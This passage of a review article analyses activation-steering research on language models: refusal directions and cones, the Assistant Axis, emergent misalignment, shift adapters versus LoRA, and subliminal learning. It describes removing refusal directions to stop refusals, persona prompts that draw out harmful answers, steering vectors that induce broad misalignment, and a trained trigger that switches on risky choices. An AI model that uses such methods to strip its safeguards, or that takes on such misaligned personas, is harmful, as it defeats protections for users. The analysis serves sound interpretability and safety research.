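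Those numbers come from strengths at which the models refuse nearly everything, so any two working directions would give similar results. The results at lower strengths are more informative. There too, the two rates rose together for every direction, though somewhat more slowly for the categories unrelated to safety. The direction for incomplete requests barely worked on Qwen 7B, which refused 50% of one group and 47% of the other, about the same as without steering.

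The directions differed much more clearly when they were removed. The researchers removed each of the 11 directions from each of the three models and tested prompts from all the categories. In 27 of the 33 cases, fewer than a quarter of the refusals became answers. Removing a single direction built from prompts across all 11 categories ended 70 to 87% of refusals. Arditi and colleagues had found single directions much more effective, but they tested only harmful requests and picked each direction for how well its removal suppressed refusal.

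Simple geometry explains most of this. Suppose there is a shared refusal axis c, and a direction r has cosine k with it. Adding a vector of strength α along r moves the activation by αk along c, while removing r takes away k² of a component that lies along c. Suppose also that each of the 11 directions is an equal mix of c and a part unique to that direction, so that every pair has a cosine of 0.5 and k is about 0.71. Adding any one of them is then 71% as effective as adding c, but removing it leaves half of the shared component in place. Averaging all 11 mostly cancels the unique parts, which raises k to about 0.96, so removing the average leaves about 8% of the shared component.

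Joad and colleagues found independent signs that part of refusal is shared across categories. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In each category, they looked for features that were more active when the model rightly refused than when it rightly answered. Some of these features recurred across all the categories, while others, such as those for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or two. Adding the top ten features for any category increased refusal much more than adding randomly chosen features. The results did not fully match those of ordinary steering in Llama, where features from the category on assisting crimes made the model refuse 98% of the prompts it should answer and only 59% of those it should refuse.

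### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They used gradient descent to find vectors with two properties: adding the vector more strongly makes refusal more likely, and removing its direction stops refusals of harmful requests without changing the output on harmless ones. They then trained sets of two or more such vectors at right angles to each other, and required every direction between them to work as well. These directions form a cone, which for two vectors is like all the compass bearings from north to east. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although more of the directions performed poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

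A shared axis could explain part of this result too. If a shared axis c ran through the middle of a five-dimensional cone, each of the five vectors at the cone's edges would have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with c. Adding an edge vector would be 45% as effective as adding c, which may be enough to cause refusals. But removing an edge vector would remove only a fifth of the component along c. Removal therefore gives better evidence for several mechanisms than addition does, unless losing a fifth of that component is enough to drop it below a threshold for refusal.

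Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at right angles to the extracted one and found that removing either weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They then counted directions as independent only if removing one left the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions nearly met this standard and still affected refusal more than random ones did, though each additional direction had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together suppressed refusal more than removing one, which is consistent with each making its own contribution.

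Wollschläger and colleagues trained these vectors on targets that came from the extracted direction. They recorded what each model wrote with that direction added or removed, then searched for other directions that led to the same responses. The search shows how many directions can reproduce the effect, but it is weaker evidence that models use all of them when they ordinarily refuse. The researchers also note that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

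### What "one direction" can still mean

The claim that refusal is a matter of one direction may mean that one direction is enough to produce refusal, or that no other direction would produce it. The results from adding the direction in all 13 models support the first reading, but the findings on the 11 categories and the cones contradict the second. Joad and colleagues argue for a position in between, that steering along any refusal direction moves a model along the same scale from answering to refusing.

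Under the definition of latency, a positive result holds even if other directions also work, but negative results become harder to interpret. When removing one direction leaves refusals in place, as in Tulu, the model may be refusing through a mechanism that removing a different direction would have revealed. Similarly, if the base model's vector fails in Instruct, chat training didn't necessarily create refusal from scratch, because a different vector might work in both models.

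A single scale also leaves out the content of refusals. Steering a model along the direction for requests that treat it as a person makes it stress that it isn't human. The direction for incomplete requests produces short expressions of confusion, and the directions from one of the safety datasets produce warnings about harm or the law. A test that only counts refusals would give all these directions nearly the same score.

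## What one direction does to personas and broad misalignment

Unlike a refusal, which is one kind of answer, a persona can affect everything a model writes, including its tone, its opinions and the name it gives itself. Chat training gives a model the persona of a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates this persona from the other characters a model can play.

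### Building the Assistant Axis

The researchers studied three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 characters with help from another language model, from consultants and gamers to ghosts and oracles, and wrote five prompts for each. Each chat model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per character. A judge model discarded the answers in which the chat model didn't take on the role, and the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over the rest to get a vector for each character.

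They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first component had evaluators, reviewers and similar roles at one end and figures such as bards and ghosts at the other. The models' ordinary answers, given without any role, fell within 3% of the full range from the evaluators' end. On each of the next nine components, these answers were at least 27% of the range from either end.

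The Assistant Axis is a difference of means, the average activation for ordinary answers minus the average for characters that the model played fully. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component is above 0.71 in every model. That component is computed from the characters alone, so resemblance to the Assistant is a major way in which the characters differ, at least among the 275 on this list.

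The axis is computed by subtraction, which cancels whatever the Assistant and the characters share. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that in Gemma 3 4B, role-play personas keep a core of features associated with the Assistant, while characters in stories the model writes lack it. A chat model playing a pirate is therefore still partly the Assistant, and the axis can't capture that part.

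### Steering chat models along the axis

Lu and colleagues first steered the models away from the Assistant, using 50 roles that a model normally plays while still saying it is an AI. Without steering, Qwen in the role of a debugger said, when asked its name, that it was Qwen, a large language model. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. In the role of an economist, the steered model said it was born in São Paulo. The same direction led to both life stories, so the frozen model supplied the details that differ between them.

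The three models responded differently when steered away from the Assistant persona. Qwen mostly claimed to be human, Gemma mostly took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did each equally often. At high steering strengths, Llama and Gemma both wrote in mystical, theatrical prose. The far end of the axis is the average of hundreds of characters, so steering toward it moves the model out of the Assistant persona without specifying another.

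Steering toward the Assistant made the models harder to misuse. When prompts told a model to adopt a persona likely to go along with harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without those prompts. Steering reduced the rate significantly. The models usually still answered, but harmlessly. Llama, in the role of an eco-extremist, proposed boycotts instead of the vandalism and cyberattacks it had suggested without steering.

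In a further experiment, whenever an activation's component along the axis fell below a level typical of the Assistant, Lu and colleagues raised it to that level. This cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering overall performance on four ability tests, although the researchers had chosen the layers and the level based on results from these same tests. As with removing a direction, the constant-vector argument doesn't apply here, but the result suggests that the persona prompts work partly by moving activations along the axis.

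### Personas before chat training

The axis comes from chat models, so these results don't show whether pretraining or chat training produced it. To test this, Lu and colleagues added the axis to two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Base models continue text instead of answering questions, so they gave the models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 continuations of each opening at every steering strength.

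When steered toward the Assistant, both base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. Both also described themselves as friendlier and kinder. Their other traits changed differently, with Gemma becoming less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama becoming less creative and less curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters already present in the base model, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

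That conclusion fits the changes the two models share. However, the direction came from a chat model, so the experiment shows how a base model responds to it but not whether the base model uses it on its own. The mismatched traits also suggest that the direction doesn't correspond to the same character in both base models.

A second comparison has a similar weakness. Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma base model on answers the chat version had written in various roles, and the resulting components were nearly identical to the chat model's. The base model could produce the same result just by representing differences in writing style, such as those between a pirate and a consultant. The experiment therefore shows only that the information can be read from the base model's activations, which is the weakest of the three meanings of "latent".

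A better test takes the vectors from the base model's own writing. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* with OLMo-3 7B, whose developers published copies saved during pretraining. They had 17 of these copies continue texts about a character named Alex, who was described as evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous, or as the opposite. They used a judge model to keep only coherent continuations that fitted the description, then took a difference of means to get a vector for each trait.

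The researchers could extract working vectors as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. The directions kept changing during pretraining, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end. The evil vector reached its full effect early, but humor had barely emerged by the end.

These results are good evidence that some persona directions exist before chat training, but the effects can be modest. In one comparison on base-model text, steering toward evil raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100. Most findings replicated in Apertus-8B, a model from another family, but evil vectors extracted before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens hardly affected the chat version. The method also requires a model to write in the persona when a prompt describes it, so it can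 only find behaviors that prompts already bring out.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's persona even when the training data doesn't describe one. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on harmful examples from one narrow subject also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't account for it.

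In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the effect without changing the original model's weights. They fine-tuned six chat models on insecure code and recorded each model's activations on the same coding requests before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the differences at each layer to get a vector, then added these vectors to the original model at several layers, scaled to three times their natural length. The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, that each model answered harmfully and coherently.

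| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemma3-12B | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2% | 0.6% | 20% |

Steering had a larger effect than fine-tuning in all six models. In Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning slightly reduced harmful answers on this benchmark, but steering with the vector from the fine-tuned model increased them, so the vector doesn't simply reproduce the effect of fine-tuning.

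One reason is the size of the intervention. Cao and colleagues added vectors at four neighboring layers of Qwen3.5-27B. Each addition stays in the residual stream, so if the four vectors are similar, adding each at three times its original size moves the activations about 12 times as far as fine-tuning did. The result is also very sensitive to strength. In a separate series of runs on this model, 0.3% of answers were harmful at a strength of 1, 37% at 2.5 and none at 5, where nearly all the output was incoherent.

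The benchmark is another reason for caution, because StrongREJECT consists of requests for harmful help, and a vector can raise the score just by suppressing refusal, as removing the refusal direction does. Betley and colleagues had instead asked open questions that a well-behaved model could simply answer. Still, vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so the result doesn't come from adding just any fine-tuning shift.

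The definition allows any vector, so these results count as evidence that the behavior is latent. They also show that the original model's later layers can already turn the shift into harmful answers, since the fine-tuned weights are no longer there. But fine-tuning on thousands of examples found the direction, and the original model may never have represented anything along it, so the results are not independent evidence of what that model represented.

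### A direction from before the harmful training

Nadaf extracted directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful, so the difference in activations reflects the description. Nadaf repeated this with different descriptions in four subject areas. Each area gave a subspace spanned by four directions, and these subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

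Adding this vector to the original model at five increasing strengths produced misaligned answers 0, 0.3, 6, 20 and 45% of the time, and at least 98% of the responses were coherent. A random vector of equal length produced no misaligned answers. A version of the model fine-tuned on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to the same questions 28% of the time.

This is much better evidence than a vector from the fine-tuned model, because finding the directions involved no harmful fine-tuning. But Nadaf started with a chat model, so the experiment can't show whether pretraining or chat training produced the directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found evil vectors in base models, which makes an origin in pretraining more plausible, but those models are from different families.

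Whether harmful fine-tuning uses the same directions is a separate question. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 28% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference. But the model also no longer learned the narrow bad advice, so the removal may have left it unable to represent any bad character. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The rest may not depend on this subspace, or removal may just be less effective at that stage.

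Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the directions can depend heavily on the training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from fine-tuning on bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model increased them to 15.3%.

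Li and colleagues also measured how far each test question was from the training data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. In four models that were prompted to act evil instead of fine-tuned, the average was −0.08. These results count against the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to one general evil persona. They don't contradict Nadaf's steering result, because a model can have a direction that produces misalignment even if fine-tuning on some harmful datasets doesn't rely on it.

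Some reported effects also depend on surface features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from misalignment after only a few good examples. This apparent recovery was largely due to a difference in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Broad and narrow solutions

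A model trained on bad medical advice could learn at least two things, to give bad advice about medicine or to behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models to learn each one and compared the results. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, a model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

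Training a model to show only the narrow behavior was difficult. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work, because by the time the general misalignment had disappeared, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The researchers succeeded by penalizing any change to the original model's predictions on other subjects. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The researchers trained both the narrow and general solutions as a single steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

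They called a solution efficient if it achieved a low loss at a small size. The loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the training answers, and the size is the length of the steering vector or the corresponding measure for a LoRA. They scaled each trained solution up and down and recorded the loss at each size. The broad solution's lowest loss was below the narrow solution's, and it usually occurred at a smaller size.

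To measure stability, they mixed noise into each solution:

x' = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

Here x is the trained vector or matrix, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. At ε = 0.6, 80% of x remains. As ε increased, the narrow solution's loss rose faster than the broad one's in all three forms. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned back into the broad one.

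Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also varied the learning schedule to look for alternatives. They found no strong run with better broad behavior at a similar or lower training loss. Activations from before the narrow fine-tuning predicted which questions would get misaligned answers after it, which suggests that the original model's representations help determine how broadly the effects of fine-tuning generalize.

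### Whether the cheaper solution was already there

If a short vector has a large effect, the later layers must already be sensitive to that direction, so a vector's efficiency suggests what the model already represents. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution changed the model's predictions about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions, and that it also had more influence on pretraining text. One would expect both results if general misalignment were a well-developed concept in the model.

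In an online discussion of the early results, one of the researchers gave a different explanation for the lower loss. A model that misbehaves only on medical questions needs some internal condition to recognize them. If it fails to recognize a training example as medical, it gives the bad answer a very low probability, and the loss is very high because it is the negative logarithm of that probability. A model that always misbehaves avoids this error because it doesn't need to recognize medical questions.

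Suppose the broad model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.7. Its average loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. The narrow model gives bad answers a probability of 0.9 on 95% of the examples. On the other 5%, its condition fails and the probability is 0.001. The narrow model has the higher average probability, about 0.86, but its average loss is 0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.45. Training would favor the broad model even though the narrow model fits most of the examples better.

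This could also explain the difference in stability, since noise might make the condition misfire more often. But one participant in the discussion doubted that it would misfire much, because models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The researchers had not yet measured how often the condition misfires. The explanation also doesn't account for why the broad solution should have more influence on pretraining text, so it is at best partial.

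A single steering vector is constant and can't contain a condition that turns it on and off, so the frozen model must respond to the narrow vector differently on medical questions. The narrow behavior therefore meets the requirement for differing outputs better than the broad one, in which the model gives bad answers on every topic. If the narrow vector also meets the definition's other conditions, narrow misalignment is latent too, even though it is harder to find. Efficiency may indicate how readily training reaches a behavior, but it doesn't separate behaviors the model already had from those it lacked.

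The solution that training reaches also depends on which layers are trained. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice and found that updating only the last few layers limited how far the behavior spread to other subjects, even when the models learned it well. Steering instead produced the most unsafe answers at the middle layers, and the layers where it worked best didn't explain how fine-tuned behavior spreads.

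### Steering 50 behaviors

The experiments so far concern a few personas. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering on 50 behaviors in five groups, using Llama 3.1 8B. They computed each vector as a difference of means over 200 examples and added it at layer 15. They list steering, prompting and fine-tuning as methods, but report results only for steering and prompting. A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the intended behavior, from 0 to 100.

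| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 91 | 88 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or sycophancy | 71 | 69 |
| Character types, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67 | 89 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51 | 89 |

The fifth group, style and format, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, for example, but often did worse than prompting at writing in capital letters. Bas and Novak conclude that steering works well for a model's general dispositions and badly for personas that depend on specific knowledge.

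The ranking is less firm than it looks in the table. In the experiment on steering strength, character types and style reached the highest scores at moderate strengths, while personality traits and misalignment peaked lower and declined sooner, so the order of the groups depends on how the comparison accounts for steering strength.

Answers were also much less coherent with steering than with prompting (an average of 49 out of 100, against about 88) and less relevant to the question (44, against around 80). Many of the high scores would therefore fail the definition's requirement that other abilities survive. This damage may even have raised some of them. Steering increased hallucination scores by more than 60 points over prompting, but a model that no longer follows the question will also tend to make things up, and Bas and Novak report no random-vector controls.

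The low scores are no better as evidence that a behavior is missing. Llama scored 89 on public figures when prompted, so it had the knowledge to imitate Marie Curie. Steering with one extracted vector at one layer failed to bring out that knowledge, but a trained vector or a different layer might have worked better. Bas and Novak also could not predict the failures from the examples used to build each vector. Across the 50 behaviors, the difference between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well steering worked.

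## Constant vectors trained to do the work of fine-tuning

The 50 vectors that Bas and Novak tested came from differences of means. Training a vector on examples gives steering a better chance of working and makes the comparison with fine-tuning fair, since both methods can learn from the same data. Gröger and colleagues made this comparison on 17 tasks and 18 models with 0.5 billion to 27 billion parameters. The tasks have short, labeled answers and include yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice exams and sorting news articles by topic. The researchers conclude that a model already holds most of what fine-tuning seems to give it, and that adapting it to a task mainly requires adding a constant vector to its activations. They first decomposed trained LoRAs, then trained constant vectors to replace them.

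### Splitting a LoRA update in two

Write ΔW for the low-rank matrix that LoRA adds to a weight matrix, and μ for the average of the incoming activation z over many inputs. What LoRA adds to the output is then

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, while the second varies and averages zero. If ΔW multiplies by 2 and the three inputs are 9, 10 and 11, LoRA adds 18, 20 and 22, which is a shared 20 plus −2, 0 and 2 respectively.

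The shared part is large in this example only because the inputs have a large average. Almost any ΔW would give the same pattern, so the size of the shared part proves little. On the 17 tasks, the change a trained LoRA made to one input's activations had an average cosine of 0.91 with the LoRA's mean change over all inputs, compared with 0.84 for LoRAs with random weights.

Running the model with one part missing is more informative. Gröger and colleagues estimated μ at the last token of 300 held-out prompts. They then tested each LoRA with only its shared part (ΔWμ in place of ΔWz at every token) and with only its varying part. The table gives the share of LoRA's gain over the original model that each version kept.

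| Benchmarks | Shared part only | Shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification (3 tasks) | 97% | 59% |
| Commonsense questions (4) | 87% | 58% |
| Science questions (3) | 78% | 49% |
| Specialist subjects, such as law and medicine (4) | 79% | 73% |
| Sentence completion (1) | 66% | 61% |
| Expert-level questions (2) | 69% | 66% |
| All 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| French, bullet points and two personas | 88% | 33% |
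| Simple rules, such as repeating the input | 92% | 57% |

For the 17 tasks, the two percentages add up to 146%, so the parts overlap in the gain they can produce. The shared part is nearly enough alone, but LoRA can also achieve much of its gain without it. Two other ways of removing the shared part left more of the gain, 75% and 84%. These results support the claim that adding a constant vector is often sufficient, but not the stronger claim that LoRA works mainly by doing so. The stronger claim fits French, bullet points and the personas better, since LoRA loses two-thirds of its gain there without the shared part.

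The percentages also depend on which tokens the researchers average over and on the update's low rank. When they averaged over all the tokens of the prompt instead of only the last one, the shared part alone kept 70% of the gain on the tasks, and the rest of the update kept 93%. When they trained the same matrices in full, the shared part alone kept 69% of the gain on French, bullet points and the personas, compared with 87% for LoRA.

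### Training the constant part directly

A LoRA's shared part still consists of several vectors per layer, one for each adapted matrix, while the shift adapter has only one vector per layer. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters and LoRAs on the same examples and chose a learning rate separately for each model, task and method. Average accuracy was 0.620 for the original models, 0.746 with shift adapters, 0.745 with rank-8 LoRAs and 0.718 with full fine-tuning.

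Full fine-tuning can change a model in far more ways than a shift adapter can, so its lower score probably reflects the training setup, which gave it the same 500 steps as LoRA. The shift adapter's match with LoRA is more meaningful, because the two methods also tended to succeed on the same questions. When one method correctly answered a question that the original model had missed, the other did so 82% of the time. Chance agreement would have been 51%, and two training runs of the same method agreed 82 to 85% of the time.

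The shift adapters also did little harm to other abilities. Each raised accuracy on its own task by 12 points on average and lowered it on the other 16 tasks by 0.4 points, the same drop that random vectors of equal length caused. This satisfies the last clause of the definition, at least for abilities that short-answer tests can measure.

But every layer receives its own vector, so the match with LoRA doesn't show that one direction at one site is enough. Separate vectors can encode more information than a single one, and later vectors can restore the intended change in the activations where the effect of an earlier vector has faded.

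### How much of the gain is answer format

A model may distinguish two kinds of input and still give them the same label. Suppose it classifies reviews by comparing its scores for "positive" and "negative". "Positive" leads by 5 points on favorable reviews and by 1 point on unfavorable ones, so the model calls every review positive. If a constant vector lowers the lead by 3 points, the leads become 2 and −2, and the model labels every review correctly. The ability was latent because the frozen model already separated the reviews, but the vector only moved the threshold, so it would be misleading to say that it unlocked expertise in judging reviews.

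The largest gains came from tasks where such corrections could help a lot. With shift adapters, accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.99 on DBpedia, where the model identifies an article's topic, and from 0.64 to 0.90 on AG News, a similar task. These two tasks account for about a third of the total gain across the 17 tasks. Accuracy rose only from 0.51 to 0.54 on medical entrance exams and from 0.21 to 0.28 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. LoRA did no better on either, so neither method could make up for missing knowledge.

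Four solved examples in the prompt provide a rough check on how much of LoRA's gain comes from format, since they show the model which labels to use and how to write them. On four of the tasks, the examples raised accuracy by 0.07 on average, while LoRA raised it by 0.17. The examples therefore produced about 40% of LoRA's gain, when they should have produced most of it if format explained everything. The 40% isn't a precise estimate of format's share, because examples can convey more than format and can also confuse a small model. In one run, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on AG News fell by 27 points.

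### Writing systems during pretraining

If constant vectors only elicit behaviors a model has already learned, they should fail on a model that hasn't yet learned the behavior. Gröger and colleagues tested this on copies of OLMo-2-7B saved during pretraining. They tried to make the copies answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai and Bengali. Every copy trained on the finished chat model's answers to the same 160 questions. They counted a writing system as produced if it appeared in most of 40 held-out answers. The table gives the range over three training runs.

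| Method | After 9 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| LoRA, shared part only | 0 | 37–40 |
| LoRA, shared part removed | 0 | 0 |
| Shift adapter | 7–8 | 38–41 |
| Random vectors of equal length | 0 | 0 |
| Two example answers in the prompt | 6–13 | 17–21 |

At 9 billion tokens, LoRA learned nearly every writing system, so the training answers contained enough information. The shift adapter, trained on the same answers, produced only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, it had nearly caught up with LoRA. The training answers and the size of the vectors hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from the frozen model.

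This supports the definition because a test for latent behavior must be able to fail even where teaching would succeed. If shift adapters could teach a model as LoRA can, they should have produced about 40 writing systems at 9 billion tokens as well. LoRA succeeded at both points, so its success is poor evidence of what the model already represented.

Gradient descent may have missed a constant vector that would have worked at 9 billion tokens. Two results make this less likely, though neither rules it out. The shared part of the trained LoRA produced no writing systems at that point, and almost all of them later. When the researchers started the search from the average effect of two example answers, it produced at most two writing systems.

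The shift adapter improved gradually. In a separate series of runs, it produced 6 writing systems at 9 billion tokens, 22 at 21 billion, 30 at 55 billion and 41 at 105 billion. The pattern also appeared in Pythia-12B, which another lab trained on different data. In that model, LoRA produced at least 39 of 40 writing systems from the first checkpoint on, at 2.1 billion tokens. The shift adapter produced none at the first checkpoint and 32 to 39 from 170 billion tokens on.

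The scoring counts only the script, so an answer in Thai letters passes even if it is wrong or barely Thai, though automatic checks reject very short or repetitive text. At 9 billion tokens, two examples in the prompt brought out as many as 13 writing systems, while the shift adapter never brought out more than 8. The model may have copied some letters from the examples, but if it did more than copy, the shift adapter's failure makes the model seem to lack more than it did.

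The two methods showed no comparable gap on the 17 tasks. At the 9-billion-token checkpoint, neither method did better than always giving the most common answer on 14 of them, and at every later checkpoint the two methods' average accuracies stayed within 0.01 of each other. The model apparently couldn't learn these subjects from LoRA's training sets, so LoRA's gains at later checkpoints probably also came from eliciting what the model already knew.

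Gröger and colleagues also compared different tasks within each of four models. They gave the models lists of invented words and trained shift adapters to apply rules with three possible answers. Before this training, they checked whether a linear probe could recover the right answer from the original model's activations. For rules based on the first letter or the number of words, the probes were 77 to 100% accurate and the shift adapters 70 to 100% on new lists. For rules based on the total number of letters or vowels, both stayed close to the 33% expected by chance.

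A rank-64 LoRA reached 55% and 52% on the vowel rule in the two models where the researchers tried it, compared with 37% and 36% for the shift adapter. LoRA therefore added something that the vectors couldn't, though its accuracy was still far from perfect. Across all the rules and models, probe accuracy and shift-adapter accuracy had a correlation of 0.98, but this is less impressive than it looks because most results fall into two clusters, one near chance and one near perfect.

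### Weight updates as changes to activations

Steering a layer with a constant vector amounts to changing its bias, which helps explain why a vector and a weight change can have similar effects. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes a steered layer's output as Wh + (b + mv), where W is the weight matrix, h the incoming activation, b the constant bias, v the steering vector and m its strength.

A change to the matrix W is harder to match. Changing W by ΔW adds ΔWh to the output, while changing the incoming activation h by Δh adds WΔh. The two have the same effect on a given input if WΔh = ΔWh. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* for the kind of MLP that most current models use. They found that, for small changes, steering before the MLP can account for every term in the fine-tuning update except the one from the MLP's last matrix,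 while steering after the MLP can account for that term as well.

The derivation is a first-order approximation, so it may be inaccurate when the changes are large. It also doesn't imply that one vector will work for every input, because the Δh that matches a weight change generally depends on h. Adila and colleagues' main method therefore uses two small matrices to compute the vector it adds from the activation. On six benchmarks and four models, it came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average.

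With one constant vector per layer instead, the average gap grew to between 1.7 and 4.7 points, depending on the model. The largest shortfall was on ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists of numbers. Qwen 3 4B scored 65.3% there with constant vectors, 74.0% with the method that varies with the input, and 77.1% after full fine-tuning. Gröger and colleagues, however, found that constant vectors scored almost 3 points higher than full fine-tuning, so which one does better depends on the tasks and training setup.

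Adila and colleagues also show that steering and fine-tuning can produce different functions. When a layer adds F(x) to its input x, fine-tuning the layer's last matrix can reweight F(x) without changing x. Steering after the layer acts on the sum, so it generally can't adjust F(x) and x separately.

### LoRAs that learn a single direction

The LoRAs in these comparisons changed every layer, but a LoRA on one layer is easier to compare with one vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained single-layer LoRAs on Gemma 3 12B to study out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws conclusions that are not stated in its fine-tuning data. For example, after fine-tuning on the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, a model may be able to name the city.

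The researchers recorded the vectors each LoRA added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On three of the four tasks, nearly all the added vectors lay along the same line, even though these LoRAs had a rank of 64 and could have added vectors in many directions.

Wang and colleagues then trained single vectors from scratch, which matched or outperformed the LoRAs on the same three tasks. For the city task, they added the vector only where the code name appeared, so the vector had to indicate which city the name stood for, while the frozen model supplied the information about that city. Different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other, which suggests that many directions can lead to the same behavior.

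The fourth task makes it harder to argue that a constant vector can only elicit behavior the model already represents. The researchers trained the model to make risky choices when its system prompt contained a trigger and safe choices otherwise. A single vector, added to the last token with or without the trigger, produced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. As in the constant-vector argument, the frozen model computes the difference between the two cases. But the trigger is arbitrary, so the model had no obvious reason to associate it with risk before training.

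Wang and colleagues suggest that the trigger's internal representation lined up by chance with a direction for risk, and that the vector made the model attend to that representation. Their early evidence is that the effect disappeared when they restored the original attention queries at the last token. If they are right, the definition would count the triggered behavior as latent, although it had never been a behavior of the model in any ordinary sense. The experiment failed as a test of out-of-context reasoning, because neither the LoRA nor the vector led the model to report that it had a trigger.

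### Subliminal learning as copying a vector

Fine-tuning can also elicit a trait that the training data doesn't mention. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with the prompt "You love cats" writes sequences of numbers. Researchers filter out any reference to cats, then fine-tune a student, a copy of the same model without the prompt, on what remains. The student tends to name the cat as its favorite animal. The student can't have learned what a cat is from the numbers, so the training must have drawn on a concept the model already had.

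Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a single vector accounts for much of the effect. They computed a teacher vector from the average change the prompt made to the activations, and a student vector from the average change fine-tuning made. The two vectors grew more similar during training. Adding the student vector to the original model made the preference much more common, and undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the effect.

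When the researchers removed the teacher vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they steered the teacher with the vector instead of the prompt, the student acquired the preference.

Across 16 animals, students tended to learn the preferences that the teacher vector could produce by steering. Steering never succeeded for four of the animals, and no student came to prefer any of them. Students also copied random vectors without taking on a recognizable trait. Copying a vector is therefore not enough to produce a trait, and the model must also have a usable representation of that trait.

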